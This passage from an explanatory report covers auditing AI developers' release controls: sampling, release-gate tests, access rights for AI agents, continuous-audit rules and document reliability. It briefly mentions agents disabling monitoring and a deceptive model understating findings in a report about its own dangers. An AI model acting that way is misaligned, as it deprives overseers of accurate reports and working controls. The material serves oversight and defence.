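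These figures are also common in practice. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the national offices of six large audit firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*. Most of those that gave numbers aimed for 90 to 95 per cent confidence, with tolerable rates between 5 and 10 per cent, and they typically planned for no deviations. Christensen and colleagues calculated sample sizes of 22 to 59 from these inputs, which match the formula's results.

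If the auditor finds one deviation, they need a sample of 93 with no others to keep 95 per cent confidence in a rate under 5 per cent. Two of the firms in the survey said that the auditor could double the sample and accept the control if no more deviations appeared. This makes the test easier to pass. A control that fails 10 per cent of the time would pass a test of 22 items just under 10 per cent of the time, or about 12 per cent of the time if the auditor allowed a second try after one deviation. Another firm said it typically did not expand its samples, because it would probably find more deviations.

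The formula works only if every release has the same chance of selection. Five of the six firms also allow haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system, but Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to choose unbiased samples this way. For example, an auditor might well pick the best-known releases. A random number generator avoids that, as long as the auditor runs it and does not replace an item because its paperwork is hard to find. If the paperwork cannot be found, the PCAOB says the auditor should ordinarily count the item as a deviation.

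### Short lists need exact probabilities

The formula treats the list as endless. This hardly matters for 10,000 invoices, but for 57 releases the formula would require a sample of 59. The PCAOB similarly says that, in tests of account balances, the length of the list has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the list is very short.

For a short list, the auditor can calculate the exact probability. Suppose 3 of the 57 releases are bad and the auditor tests 36. The sample comes out clean only if all 3 are among the 21 releases left out, and the chance of this is 21/57 × 20/56 × 19/55, or 4.5 per cent. With a sample of 35 it would be 5.3 per cent, so 36 is the smallest sample that can rule out three or more bad releases with 95 per cent confidence.

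| Bad releases among the 57 | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Sample needed to rule out that many at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 per cent | 55 |
| 2 | 31 per cent | 44 |
| 3 | 17 per cent | 36 |
| 4 | 9 per cent | 30 |
| 5 | 5 per cent | 25 |

A sample of 25 is a reasonable size in a financial audit, and it would probably reveal a control that had broken down completely. But if only one release had gone unreviewed, the sample would be more likely to miss it than to find it. To be 95 per cent confident that no release went unreviewed, the auditor would have to test 55 of the 57, so it would make sense to test them all.

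Suppose the example developer's auditor had skipped the reconciliation and drawn 25 releases from the 52 in the log. The chance of missing both unexcused late sign-offs would be 27/52 × 26/51, or 26 per cent, and the sample could not include any of the 5 unlogged releases. Testing 40 of the 52 would cut the chance of missing both late sign-offs to 5 per cent but would still miss every unlogged release. A sample of 25 from the full list of 57 would have only about a 1 per cent chance of missing all 7 deviations, so at this company completing the list improves the test far more than enlarging the sample.

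### Customary sample sizes

Many auditors set sample sizes using a scale based on how often a control operates, rather than calculating a size for each control. The numbers vary by firm, but the following are typical.

| How often the control operates | Occasions in a year | Customary sample | Chance of missing a single deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 1 | None |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | 50 per cent |
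| Monthly | 12 | 2 to 5 | 83 to 58 per cent |
| Weekly | 52 | 5 to 15 | 90 to 71 per cent |
| Every working day | About 250 | 20 to 40 | 92 to 84 per cent |
| Many times a day | Thousands | 25 to 60 | Over 90 per cent |

The scale comes from audit firms' own manuals and from professional guidance, not from the auditing standards discussed here. The PCAOB lists the frequency of a control among the factors that affect its risk, but gives no sample size for each frequency. Firms' sampling policies generally build on statistical tables like those in the audit guide of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which Christensen and colleagues used for their calculation.

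The sample sizes in the bottom row of the scale, 25 and 60, are slightly above the formula's 22 and 59. The samples for quarterly, monthly and weekly controls are much too small to support the same confidence, and are better understood as conventions about a reasonable amount of work.

The example developer logged 52 releases, an average of one a week, so an auditor using the scale would test between 5 and 15 of them. A sample of 5 would miss both unexcused late sign-offs 82 per cent of the time, and a sample of 15 would miss them half the time. If the auditor tested 5 and found nothing wrong, they could be 90 per cent confident only that fewer than 19 of the 52 were bad.

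Financial auditors accept such small samples partly because they usually test the account balances directly as well, so the sample of controls is only part of their evidence. The PCAOB also points out that a deviation does not necessarily cause an error in the accounts, since a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper. Similarly, a model released without a sign-off may be harmless. But auditors of safety processes can rely much less on direct testing, because no test of a model's safety is as dependable as counting the stock in a warehouse.

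### When to test every release

The PCAOB accepts sampling because examining all the data usually costs too much for the risk involved. If that cost does not justify accepting the uncertainty of a sample, the only alternative is to examine everything, which the PCAOB considers seldom necessary in a financial audit.

A developer's releases are a good candidate for this exception. The list is short, and one unreviewed release of a dangerous model could do great harm. A tolerable rate of 5 per cent, which sounds strict for invoices, would allow nearly three unreviewed releases a year at the example developer. If the framework promises a sign-off before every release, the auditor needs to know whether any release went out without one, and can only find out by testing them all.

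Testing every release is also a modest amount of work. If it takes 20 minutes to find an approval, check the version and compare the time with the server log, all 57 releases would take 19 hours, against about 8 hours for a sample of 25. Software can make the same comparison for every event once the records are in a usable form. After testing all 57, the auditor can report that 7 lacked a timely sign-off or a waiver, without needing a confidence level.

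Reading an evaluation report closely or rerunning part of the evaluation could take days, and testing every release that way could exhaust the audit budget. A sensible plan would apply these deeper tests to every release of a model near a capability threshold, every emergency release and every release with a waiver, plus a random selection of the rest. The auditor can project the results of the random selection onto the releases it came from, but should report the hand-picked releases separately. The company should not know in advance which ordinary releases the auditor will choose. For the same reason, the PCAOB wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year.

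Sampling is more useful for long lists, such as the list of minor changes. If the example developer made 900 minor changes in the year, the auditor could test 59 at random to see whether any should have counted as a release. If none should have, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 45 of the 900 were misclassified, but many releases could still have gone unreviewed. The auditor would do better to search the change records for anything that touched a safeguard or a limit, examine all of those, and sample the rest.

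Testing every release removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but the test can still miss problems, for example if the tester looks for an approval without checking its date or the version it names.

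## Automated release gates, access rights and continuous testing

The example developer's automated gate needs far less testing than the safety committee's sign-offs, because software applies the same rules every time. According to *ASA 330*, a standard from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, an automated control should keep working the same way unless somebody changes the software or the tables and files it uses. The PCAOB likewise says entirely automated controls do not generally break down through human failure.

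### Testing each condition once

The gate should let a version through only if the registry holds an evaluation report and a committee sign-off for that exact version. The auditor asks an engineer to submit a dummy model (a small harmless file) and changes one condition at a time.

| What the registry holds for the dummy | What the gate should do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Report and sign-off | Let it through | Lets it through |
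| Sign-off only | Block it and notify the committee | Blocks it and sends the notice |
| Report only | Block it and notify the committee | Blocks it and sends the notice |
| Both entries, but for an earlier version with the same name | Block it | Blocks it |
| Both entries, but a release engineer entered the sign-off | Block it | Lets it through |
| Both entries, but the registry is offline when the gate checks | Block it | Blocks it |

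The fifth test exposes a fault because the gate checks that a sign-off exists but not who entered it. The last test is useful because engineers sometimes design a check to let everything through when it cannot reach its data, so that a database failure does not stop a launch.

The six tests might take an afternoon. The auditor should run them on the live gate, or on a test copy after confirming that it has the same code and settings.

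The results show how the gate worked on the day of the tests. To rely on them for the whole year, the auditor needs evidence that nobody changed the gate, switched it off or gave it false entries at other times. That evidence comes from IT general controls, which govern who can access, change and operate a system. The PCAOB expects an automated control to carry less risk than a manual one only if the relevant IT general controls work.

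### Access, change and operations

AUASB's *Considerations for Understanding General IT Controls* (2021) sorts these controls by the process they protect. The table applies them to the model registry and to the deployment pipeline, the software that moves an approved model onto the servers.

| Family | Typical controls | What could go wrong in a release |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Staff log in as themselves, have only the rights their jobs require, and lose them when they leave or move | A former committee member's account can still approve models |
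| Change | Somebody tests and approves each change, and the people who write changes cannot install them | An engineer removes the check for an evaluation report and installs the new gate alone |
| Operations | Only authorised staff can schedule jobs, and somebody monitors failures, backups and intrusions | A scheduled job copies new weights to a server that the gate does not cover |

The auditor has to check these controls in the application that staff see, the database beneath it, the operating system and the network. A person who has no "approve" button in the registry might still be able to write "approved" into its database. AUASB's *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) gives a financial example. An auditor tests software that matches invoices to orders, and the controls over changes to that software, and finds that both work. But nobody controls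 access to the database holding the usernames and passwords of the people who can make changes, so the auditor may be unable to rely on either result.

### Who can get round the gate

The auditor can check most of this by finding out who can mark a model as approved, edit the gate's rules, serve weights without going through the gate, or alter the logs.

The auditor extracts from the registry and its database a list of the accounts that can give approvals, including accounts that belong to software, and compares it with the committee's membership. At the example developer, the list includes the release engineer from the walkthrough. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* describes this risk, in which IT staff gain more access than their duties require, breaking down the segregation of duties (the rule that nobody can both carry out a step and approve it).

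The engineer may not have used the right, so the auditor also searches the database log for sign-offs the engineer entered during the year. The AUASB suggests this kind of search when a general control has failed, as long as the people concerned cannot edit the log. If the search finds none, the auditor can still use the year's approvals, but the company should remove the engineer's right.

The gate's rules include its list of required entries and any list of exempt models, as well as its code. An engineer could add a model to the exempt list without touching the code. The PCAOB gives a similar example of software that calculates interest correctly only if its table of rates is correct. The auditor compares the code and settings on the first and last days of the period, then reviews every change in between, to catch any that somebody reversed before the period ended. Auditors can test the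 gate as the Cloud Security Alliance tells them to test model code, by looking for protected branches, which are copies of the code that nobody can change without authorisation, and for approvals they can trace to a reviewer.

The walkthrough had found two routes that bypass the gate. To look for others, the auditor lists every account that can read stored weights or start a job that serves them, then watches an engineer try to load the unapproved dummy on each type of server. A better design would make every server, except the isolated ones that evaluators use, refuse files without a valid approval.

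Logs matter most when another control has failed, because the auditor uses them to find out whether anybody exploited the failure. The auditor asks an administrator to try to delete a test entry, and checks the entry numbers for gaps. Ideally, the company copies its logs to a system that accepts new entries but no edits, and whose administrators have no part in releases.

If the general controls are weak and the logs are unreliable, the auditor may have to stop relying on the gate. This would be a smaller problem at the example developer than at a bank with millions of payments, because the auditor has already compared all 57 releases with the serving records. But that comparison depends on the approvals in the registry being genuine. The auditor could check them against the committee's minutes, or ask its members to confirm the decisions attributed to them.

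Auditors can sometimes carry a good test result for an automated control over to the next year, which the PCAOB calls benchmarking. They need not repeat the specific tests of the control's operation if the general controls still work and they verify that the automated control has not changed. Benchmarking suits purchased software that the company cannot modify. It is much less suitable for a release gate, because developers change their pipelines often and a mistake could be serious. Under AUASB rules, an auditor may not rely on old tests of a control that guards against a significant risk. Six tests a year is also not much of a burden.

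A gate can also become inadequate without being changed. The PCAOB describes a control designed for files that contain only positive amounts, which stops working when the company begins to post negative ones. Similarly, a gate might be built to check a single file of model weights. If the developer later starts attaching small extra files that alter the model's behaviour, the gate will still check only the main file.

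### What signed records prove

Approvals in a database are only as trustworthy as the controls on who can edit it. Digital signatures reduce this problem. Software calculates the content hash of the model's files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed those exact files. If each committee member signs approvals with a personal key and the gate verifies the signatures, an engineer can't pass the gate by typing "approved" into the database.

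Developers can also sign provenance records, which describe how a file was produced. For a model, a useful record would list the starting checkpoint, training code, data, settings and the system that ran the job. The Build track of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specification grades such records for ordinary software, starting at Level 0, which has no requirements.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against | If a developer applied it to a model |
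|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and poor documentation | The training team could still edit the record |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build | Anyone could detect a change to the weights after training |
| 3 | The platform itself is hardened against interference | Tampering during the build | Staff would find it much harder to interfere with the training job or forge its record |

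Version 1.2 of SLSA also covers source code, and its second source level concerns the code's history and provenance. An auditor could ask for the same kind of history for the gate's own code.

Training a model is only partly comparable to building software, because a company can often rebuild a program to see whether it gets the same result, but nobody will repeat a training run of several months to check a record. The auditor therefore has to rely more on the platform that produced the record and on the controls over that platform.

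Provenance records help most when a model's hash changes between approval and release for an ordinary reason, such as engineers compressing the weights to make the model cheaper to run. A signed record from the compression system then links the file on the server to the approved checkpoint. The auditor must still check whether anyone tested the compressed version, since compression can alter a model's behaviour.

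The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to verify that developers sign model weights and checkpoints, keep them under version control, and validate them before deployment. But a valid signature doesn't show that the evaluation was good, that the signer read it, or that the signed record covers all the training data. It also doesn't prove that a particular person approved the model, because somebody else may have used the key. The auditor should therefore find out where the company keeps its keys, who can use them, and how quickly it revokes a key when its holder leaves the committee.

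### AI agents with access rights

These access rules assume that each account belongs to a person. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems, and that some 30,000 agents ran at once on one internal platform. These self-reported figures do not show how many agents could access a release system. But any developer that works this way will have many more agents than staff on its systems, and its auditor will have to ask what each kind of agent can do.

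Agents make separation of duties harder to judge. Suppose an engineer at the example developer asks one agent to simplify the gate's settings, another to review the change, and a third to install it. The log shows three accounts, as it would if duties were properly separated. But one person started all three agents, and if they run on the same model, they will probably overlook the same mistakes. An auditor should treat all three steps as the engineer's own work, which nobody else has checked.

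The remedy is to require approval from someone other than the engineer who started the agents. This would be impractical for every change if agents write most of the code, but it is practical for a short list of files: the gate, the registry's permissions, the logging system and the evaluation code. The auditor can then check every change to those files during the year.

The second person who approves a change also has to read it. When a colleague writes the code, the reviewer is not the only person who has thought about it, but when an AI agent writes it, the reviewer may be. An engineer who approves 120 changes in four hours spends an average of two minutes on each. The auditor can easily extract approval times, pick out the quickest reviews and ask the reviewers to explain what the changes did.

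Accountability suffers if agents use their users' accounts. The AUASB's list of basic access controls includes making sure that people log in only with their own credentials. An agent that works under an engineer's login breaks this rule, and its actions are logged as the engineer's even if she had no part in them. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, rights limited to its task, an expiry time, and a record of the person who answers for it. To test this, the auditor picks some agent actions from the registry's log and asks who was responsible for each. The company should be able to name a person, because no individual is accountable if it can name only a team.

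The usual periodic review of access rights does not work at this scale. At 30 seconds per account, reviewing 30,000 agents would take 250 hours, and many would have finished their tasks before the reviewer reached them. A company can instead review the templates from which it creates agents. The software that issues rights from those templates is an automated control, so the auditor can test it the same way as the gate. For example, an agent from each template could try to enter a sign-off, and the registry should reject every attempt.

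A conflict also arises when a developer gives staff its newest model before approving its release, because the model might then work as an agent on the code that evaluates it or on the registry that will record its approval. The reports of agents disabling monitoring at OpenAI justify a control for this risk. No model version should be able to edit the gate, the logs or the evaluations that decide its own release.

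Agents can be easier to control than people in some respects. Engineers tend to accumulate access over the years, while a company can give an agent one permission for ten minutes and record everything it does. But there is still little published guidance. The Cloud Security Alliance's entry on security boundaries for agents, AIS-11, mainly concerns the safeguards and documentation of models that customers might turn into agents, so it gives auditors little help with agents that work inside the developer's own release process.

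### Rules that run all year

Many of these comparisons can run automatically. Gomez and colleagues describe continuous auditing as assessing controls and risks automatically and continually, instead of at scheduled intervals. It can find a problem within hours, and staff no longer have to collect the same logs for every audit. The data comes from the registry, the serving records, and experiment-tracking software, which logs the settings and results of each training or test run.

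The example developer's auditor might start with these rules:

```
RULE 1: access before approval
for each version in the serving records:
    first = first request from outside the training team,
            not counting the evaluators' test route
    if no sign-off for version.hash is dated before first
       and no valid waiver for version.hash is dated before first:
        alert

RULE 2: no safety test on this version
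for each version in the serving records:
    if the experiment tracker has no completed safety
       evaluation for version.hash:
        alert

RULE 3: unreviewed change to the gate
for each change to the gate's code, settings or permissions:
    owner = the person who wrote the change,
            or who answers for the agent that wrote it
    if approver is missing, or is an agent, or is owner:
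        alert
```

Rule 1 would produce seven alerts on the year's records, for the two late sign-offs that no waiver covers and the five releases missing from the log. The rule ignores the evaluators' test route, so anyone who can add a server to that route can hide a release from the rule. The auditor should check who has that right. Rule 2 would also produce an alert for a compressed copy of a tested model. The auditor could add an exception for copies with a signed conversion record, or have someone look at each one.

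Rules for detecting rare events produce many false alarms. Suppose the rules check 10,000 events in a year, and 10 of them are violations. The rules catch 9 of these and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 9,990 events, which is about 100. The auditor receives about 109 alerts, of which 9, or 8 per cent, are real. At 20 minutes each, the alerts take about 36 hours to review. After a run of false alarms, whoever reviews them may well start closing alerts without looking.

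Fewer false alarms would help much more than a better detection rate. If the rules caught all 10 violations but still flagged 1 per cent of the harmless events, only 9 per cent of alerts would be real. If they caught 9 but wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent, there would be about 19 alerts and nearly half would be real. A rule that compares two timestamps should come close to the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate once somebody has dealt with duplicate entries and servers whose clocks disagree, but a rule that flags "unusual" access to weights probably won't.

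The detection rate is hard to know, because a missed violation leaves no alert. The auditor can estimate it by planting violations, such as dummy models released without approval, and counting how many the rules find. Gomez and colleagues cite the objection that automated audit tools need auditing themselves, which leads to an "infinite regress". Planted violations partly answer this objection, because the auditor already knows what the rules should find, so the regress can reasonably stop there.

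Gomez and colleagues note that continuous auditing also requires an initial investment, engineers to maintain it, and digital skills that internal audit teams often lack. It gathers sensitive data in one place, which makes that place a target. They consider it a complement to periodic audits, best suited to the systems around a model, where an auditor needs to see problems quickly. Developers could start with rule 1, since it needs only three kinds of record and tests the most important promise.

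### Work outside the tracked systems

Automated rules can't flag work that the company's systems never record. A researcher might fine-tune a model from a notebook (an interactive document for running code) on a few spare machines and let two colleagues try it, without recording it in the tracker or the registry. The researcher may only be in a hurry, since tracking software takes time to set up.

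The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors compare the models listed in registries and experiment trackers with training job logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines. This finds untracked jobs that the company's scheduling software started. To find jobs run outside the scheduler, the auditor can compare the total machine time used with the time used by tracked runs, but this comparison is crude. If the example developer used a million machine-hours in the year and can trace 960,000 of them to tracked runs, idle machines and failed jobs might explain most of the remaining 40,000, but a 500-hour fine-tuning run could easily be among them.

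Preventing unrecorded use of models would work better. Researchers cannot use a model without leaving a record if only machines under the scheduler's control can read the weights and the scheduler records every job it starts. The auditor should also ask researchers what they do when the tracker gets in their way. They are more likely to answer frankly if the company has said that it wants to fix the tracker and will not punish people for avoiding it.

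### Management's monitoring and the auditor's tests

The company should run the same three rules itself, because it can act on an alert immediately. Its monitoring is then a control, which the auditor tests by checking who received each alert, how soon they looked into it, and what they did. The PCAOB allows auditors to test other controls less if the company's monitoring of them works well. But it expects auditors to do more of the work themselves as the risk rises, and an unreviewed release of a dangerous model is a high risk.

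The auditor should run its own rules on the original records, because a company's monitoring can have the same gaps as the process it monitors. A dashboard built from the example developer's release log would miss the five unlogged releases. The auditor also needs to see the dashboard's code, since a filter meant to reduce false alarms might hide real ones.

Under the PCAOB's definition, the auditor's procedures are not part of the company's internal control. A developer that relied on its auditor to spot unapproved releases would have no monitoring of its own, and the auditor would gradually become part of the process under audit. However, an auditor who gets an alert should tell the company the same day rather than wait for the annual report, because people may be using an unreviewed model. The auditor should also record the deviation and not count the company's response as evidence that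 the company's own monitoring works.

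## How far safety documents can be trusted as evidence

The example developer's auditor can use software to compare timestamps, but the developer's staff write much of the other evidence, including the evaluation reports, the committee's minutes and the messages approving a release. The auditor has to decide how far to trust each of these before using it to conclude that a control worked.

### What makes a record reliable

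Under the PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. If a launch manager typed 50 approvals into a spreadsheet from memory, the auditor would learn little more from reading all 50 than from reading 10.

The quality of evidence depends on its relevance to the question and on its reliability. The PCAOB considers evidence more reliable if:

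- it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company
- the auditor obtained it directly
- it is an original, not a copy or a conversion
- the company has effective controls over the information it produces, including IT general controls.

Little of the evidence in a safety audit is independent, and even an outside evaluator's report often reaches the auditor through the developer. When a company supplies electronic files it received from outside sources, the PCAOB expects auditors to find out how the company received and stored them, and either to check the files for changes or to test the controls that protect them. Asking the evaluator for its own copy is usually simpler.

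The table applies these factors to common safety records, with the most reliable at the top.

| Record | Who makes it, and when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | Software, as the event happens | Administrators may be able to edit them |
| Evaluation transcripts | Software, during the test | Evaluators may keep only some of the runs |
| Tickets | Staff, in a system that dates each change | Staff can close a batch of them long after the work |
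| Chat approvals | The approver, when deciding | They may disappear, or not name the model version |
| Committee minutes | A secretary, hours or weeks later | The secretary may leave out disagreement |
| Published system cards | The developer, at launch or afterwards | The developer chooses what to include |
| Interview answers | Staff, often months later | Memory and self-interest |

How records rank as evidence depends on the question. A server log is the best evidence of when customers first used a model, but it doesn't show whether the committee understood the risks. Chat approvals are better evidence of timing than minutes, but minutes usually record more of what the committee considered.

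System cards rank low as evidence because the evidence that matters most to a release decision often stays inside the company (Samadi 2026, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*). Auditors should treat a card as a set of claims to check against internal records.

### Checking when somebody wrote a record

A contemporaneous record is made at the time of the act it describes. A committee chair who writes down her reasons on the day of a release does not yet know how the model will behave in use. If she writes them later, after a complaint or an auditor's request, she may remember having been more careful than she was.

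Auditors can test for this in four ways.

1. File metadata. The document system records when somebody created and last changed a file. The auditor should use the server's dates, because copying a file can reset the dates on a laptop.
2. Version history. A report that four people edited over three weeks looks different from one that somebody pasted in whole the night before the audit. Pasting isn't proof of backdating, since the writer may have drafted the text elsewhere.
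3. Cross-dating. The auditor compares the document with events that somebody else's system recorded. A report dated 12 May can't have been finished that day if it quotes a test that ended on 13 May. Access logs also show whether committee members opened the report before they approved the release.
4. Requests without notice. The auditor asks in the morning for the file on last week's release and watches an employee open the originals in the live system.

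For one July release at the example developer, the minutes are dated 9 July, but the secretary created the file on 2 October, a week after the auditor asked for it, so the minutes are evidence only of what the secretary remembered in October. The registry shows that the chair approved the release from her own account on 9 July and that the first access came on 13 July, so the sign-off was on time.

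The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. But if something suggests that a document is not genuine, or that somebody has changed its terms without telling the auditor, the auditor must do further work and consider how this affects the rest of the audit. One backdated report should therefore prompt a closer look at other reports by the same team.

### Rules from drug laboratories and audit firms

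Drug regulators have dealt with unreliable test records for years. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects, where CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets regulations that are. It summarises good data with the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, original or a true copy, and accurate.

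Many of the FDA's answers to manufacturers would suit a safety evaluation team.

| In a drug laboratory | In a safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Save the data after each step, and investigate aborted runs | Save every run, including those that crashed or that somebody stopped |
| Do not write results on scrap paper and discard it after copying them | Keep the raw model outputs after copying the scores into a report |
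| Keep results that staff later invalidate, with the scientific reason | Keep discarded scores, with the reason for discarding them |
| Do not share logins that can change data | Give each grader and approver a separate account |
| Separate system administrators from the people responsible for the content | Do not let the head of evaluations administer the results database |
| Do not repeat a test until it passes | Do not rerun a test until the score falls below the capability threshold |

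The last rule needs adapting for AI evaluations. Evaluators have good reason to repeat a test with better prompts and tools to get a higher score, but repeating it to get a lower one needs a written justification. If the developer keeps a record of every run, the auditor can see which happened.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, financial auditors must also finish their procedures and reviews before the client may use their report, then assemble their own final file within 14 days. After that they may not delete anything, and any addition must show its date, author and reason. The limit used to be 45 days, and Bramwell reports in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter limit reduces the opportunity to alter files improperly.

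An AI developer could copy this rule almost unchanged. The evaluation, the report and the approval would all have to be complete before first access. Staff would then have 14 days to gather the records into a locked file, which would leave time for filing after a hurried launch.

### Public reports that come late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had pledged in 2023 to publish safety reports for major new models. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) adds that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

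The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), an AI governance expert called the card "meager".

Google's explanation may well be true, since a company can test a model properly and be slow to publish the results. An auditor would treat evaluation before release and publication at release as separate controls. The late model card is a failure of the publication control. Dated internal results for the released version would show whether the testing was done before release.

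Outsiders can also lose track of when a document first appeared. Google's own copy of the card shows the date of an update, 9 May, while a copy on another website shows the original date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives one date per model, which may be the date of publication or of the latest update. Auditors should save a copy of each public document on the day of the release.

In February 2026, a dispute arose over which model Google's safety tests covered. On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the Midas Project's account. The group asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro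 and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that the company had carried out further tests.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Google, the model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted in Deep Think the previous week. This supports the Midas Project's suspicion that users had a new model before its card appeared, but it does not show that the model was untested. An auditor could compare the content hash of the model that served Deep Think on 12 February with the hash in the evaluation records.

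Some companies release models without a card. Fortune reported that xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, and that the company said it had carried out internal evaluations but gave no details. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) found that Grok 4.6 also had no card when it came out in August 2026.

A published system card can also omit something the company's framework calls for. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) reports a Midas Project complaint that OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra omit risk tiers described in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI disputes the accusation. An omission alone wouldn't show whether staff assigned the tiers internally, so an auditor would ask for the internal ratings and their dates.

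Late reports now carry legal risk in California because SB 53's fines also apply to large developers that fail to publish a required document, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### Approvals in disappearing messages

Suppose the chair of a safety committee approves a release in a chat message that disappears after seven days, and an engineer then types "approved by chair" into the registry. Six months later, the engineer's entry is the only record of the approval. The chair may confirm it in an interview, but the PCAOB's rule for auditors' own files is a sensible guide here. Under that rule, an oral explanation can clarify written evidence but is not persuasive on its own. Without other written evidence, the auditor should count the release as a deviation.

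Companies delete messages for ordinary reasons, such as privacy and storage costs, but approvals need a permanent record. The FDA treats an e-mail that authorises the release of a batch of drugs as an official record, and a developer should treat a chat approval the same way. Better still, staff could discuss releases in chat and record approvals only in the registry, from the approver's own account.

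The auditor should also ask when the company last changed its deletion settings. A company that cut its retention period from a year to a week just after agreeing to an audit should have to explain why.

### Documents under legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential legal advice from courts and opposing parties. Homewood and colleagues list this as an advantage of hiring a law firm to review compliance, because the privilege can also cover the review's findings. They also note that a review could later help to establish negligence if it shows that the company knew of a danger and did not respond. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI give developers another reason to involve lawyers early.

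Legal privilege can keep an auditor from seeing the most important evidence. If a lawyer commissions the analysis of a safety incident, the company may refuse to share it, partly because showing it to an outsider can end the privilege in American courts. Even if the refusal is proper, the auditor has to work without the analysis.

The usual compromise is to separate facts from legal advice. The date of a test, its score and the names of those who approved the release belong in an ordinary evaluation report, and the lawyers' opinion on liability goes in another document. The company can then give the auditor a list of the documents it has withheld, with their dates, authors, recipients and general subjects. If the only record of a committee's decision has been withheld, the auditor can't conclude that the control operated and should say so in the audit report.

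### Documents that language models draft

Staff can now ask a language model to write minutes, evaluation reports and the reasons for an approval. Inventing detailed, consistent minutes for all 57 of the example developer's releases would once have taken a person weeks. A model could produce them in an afternoon, including plausible objections and replies. Detail and good prose are therefore much weaker evidence than they used to be that a meeting took place, and the dating tests matter more.

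A model's draft can still be useful evidence. An automatic transcript made during a meeting may be more accurate than a secretary's recollection two weeks later. But the transcript or recording is the original record, and the model's summary is derived from it. Deleting the recording once the summary exists would be like a drug laboratory throwing away the scrap paper on which it first wrote its results.

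The auditor needs to know which model drafted the report, from what material, and which person read and adopted it. The auditor should then check a random sample of the report's figures against the raw outputs. This check won't detect missing results, so the auditor should also pick some test runs and look for them in the report.

The conflict of interest is greater when a developer uses the model under review, or a closely related one, to draft the report on that model's dangers. A deceptive model could understate a finding, and even an honest one may share the weaknesses of the model it describes. The simplest control is to have a person write the conclusions from the raw results.

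If a committee member asks a model to write three paragraphs explaining why she gave approval, the text will read like a good explanation but may show nothing about what she thought. To learn her reasons, the auditor would have to question her without letting her consult the document.

### When the documents are weak

The main remedy for an unreliable document is to corroborate it with records that different people or systems made. If the minutes of a committee meeting are unreliable, for example, the video-call log may show who attended and for how long, the document system may show who opened the evaluation report, and an outside evaluator may still have the questions that a member sent the day before. Minutes and a registry entry typed by the same secretary count as one source. If two sources conflict, the PCAOB expects the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the difference.

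Observation helps auditors test controls that leave few written records. They might sit in on a committee meeting or watch an evaluator grade answers. But observing a meeting in November doesn't make up for missing records from March.

Interviews can reveal unwritten habits but depend on what people are willing to say. Homewood and colleagues write that employees may censor themselves because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Employees can also have a financial reason to stay quiet, because a successful launch can raise the value of everyone's shares. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people sometimes acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward.

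Examining messages can make the written record less complete, because staff who expect an auditor to read their chats may take sensitive discussions elsewhere. An auditor who finds no arguments about safety in a year of messages should not assume that there were none.

Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and clear instructions on what employees may tell a reviewer. Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team. If only two people ran the biological tests, any specific complaint about the tests will identify its source. The auditor can use the complaint as a lead, find a log or draft that shows the same thing, and cite only that document.

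Specific questions also work better than general ones. Employees tend to answer yes to "Do you feel able to raise concerns?", but if the auditor asks "When did you finish the report on the July model, and who asked you to change it?", the auditor can check the answer against the version history. If an employee says that the team wrote a report after the event, the company should open a formal investigation, as the FDA requires when a drug manufacturer hears that someone may have falsified records.

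## Testing expert safety sign-offs

Suppose the records of the example developer's May release are genuine and show that the chair of the safety committee approved the right version from her own account, four days before the first customer request. An auditor who checks only these records knows that she approved the release, but not whether she or anyone else on the committee reviewed it.

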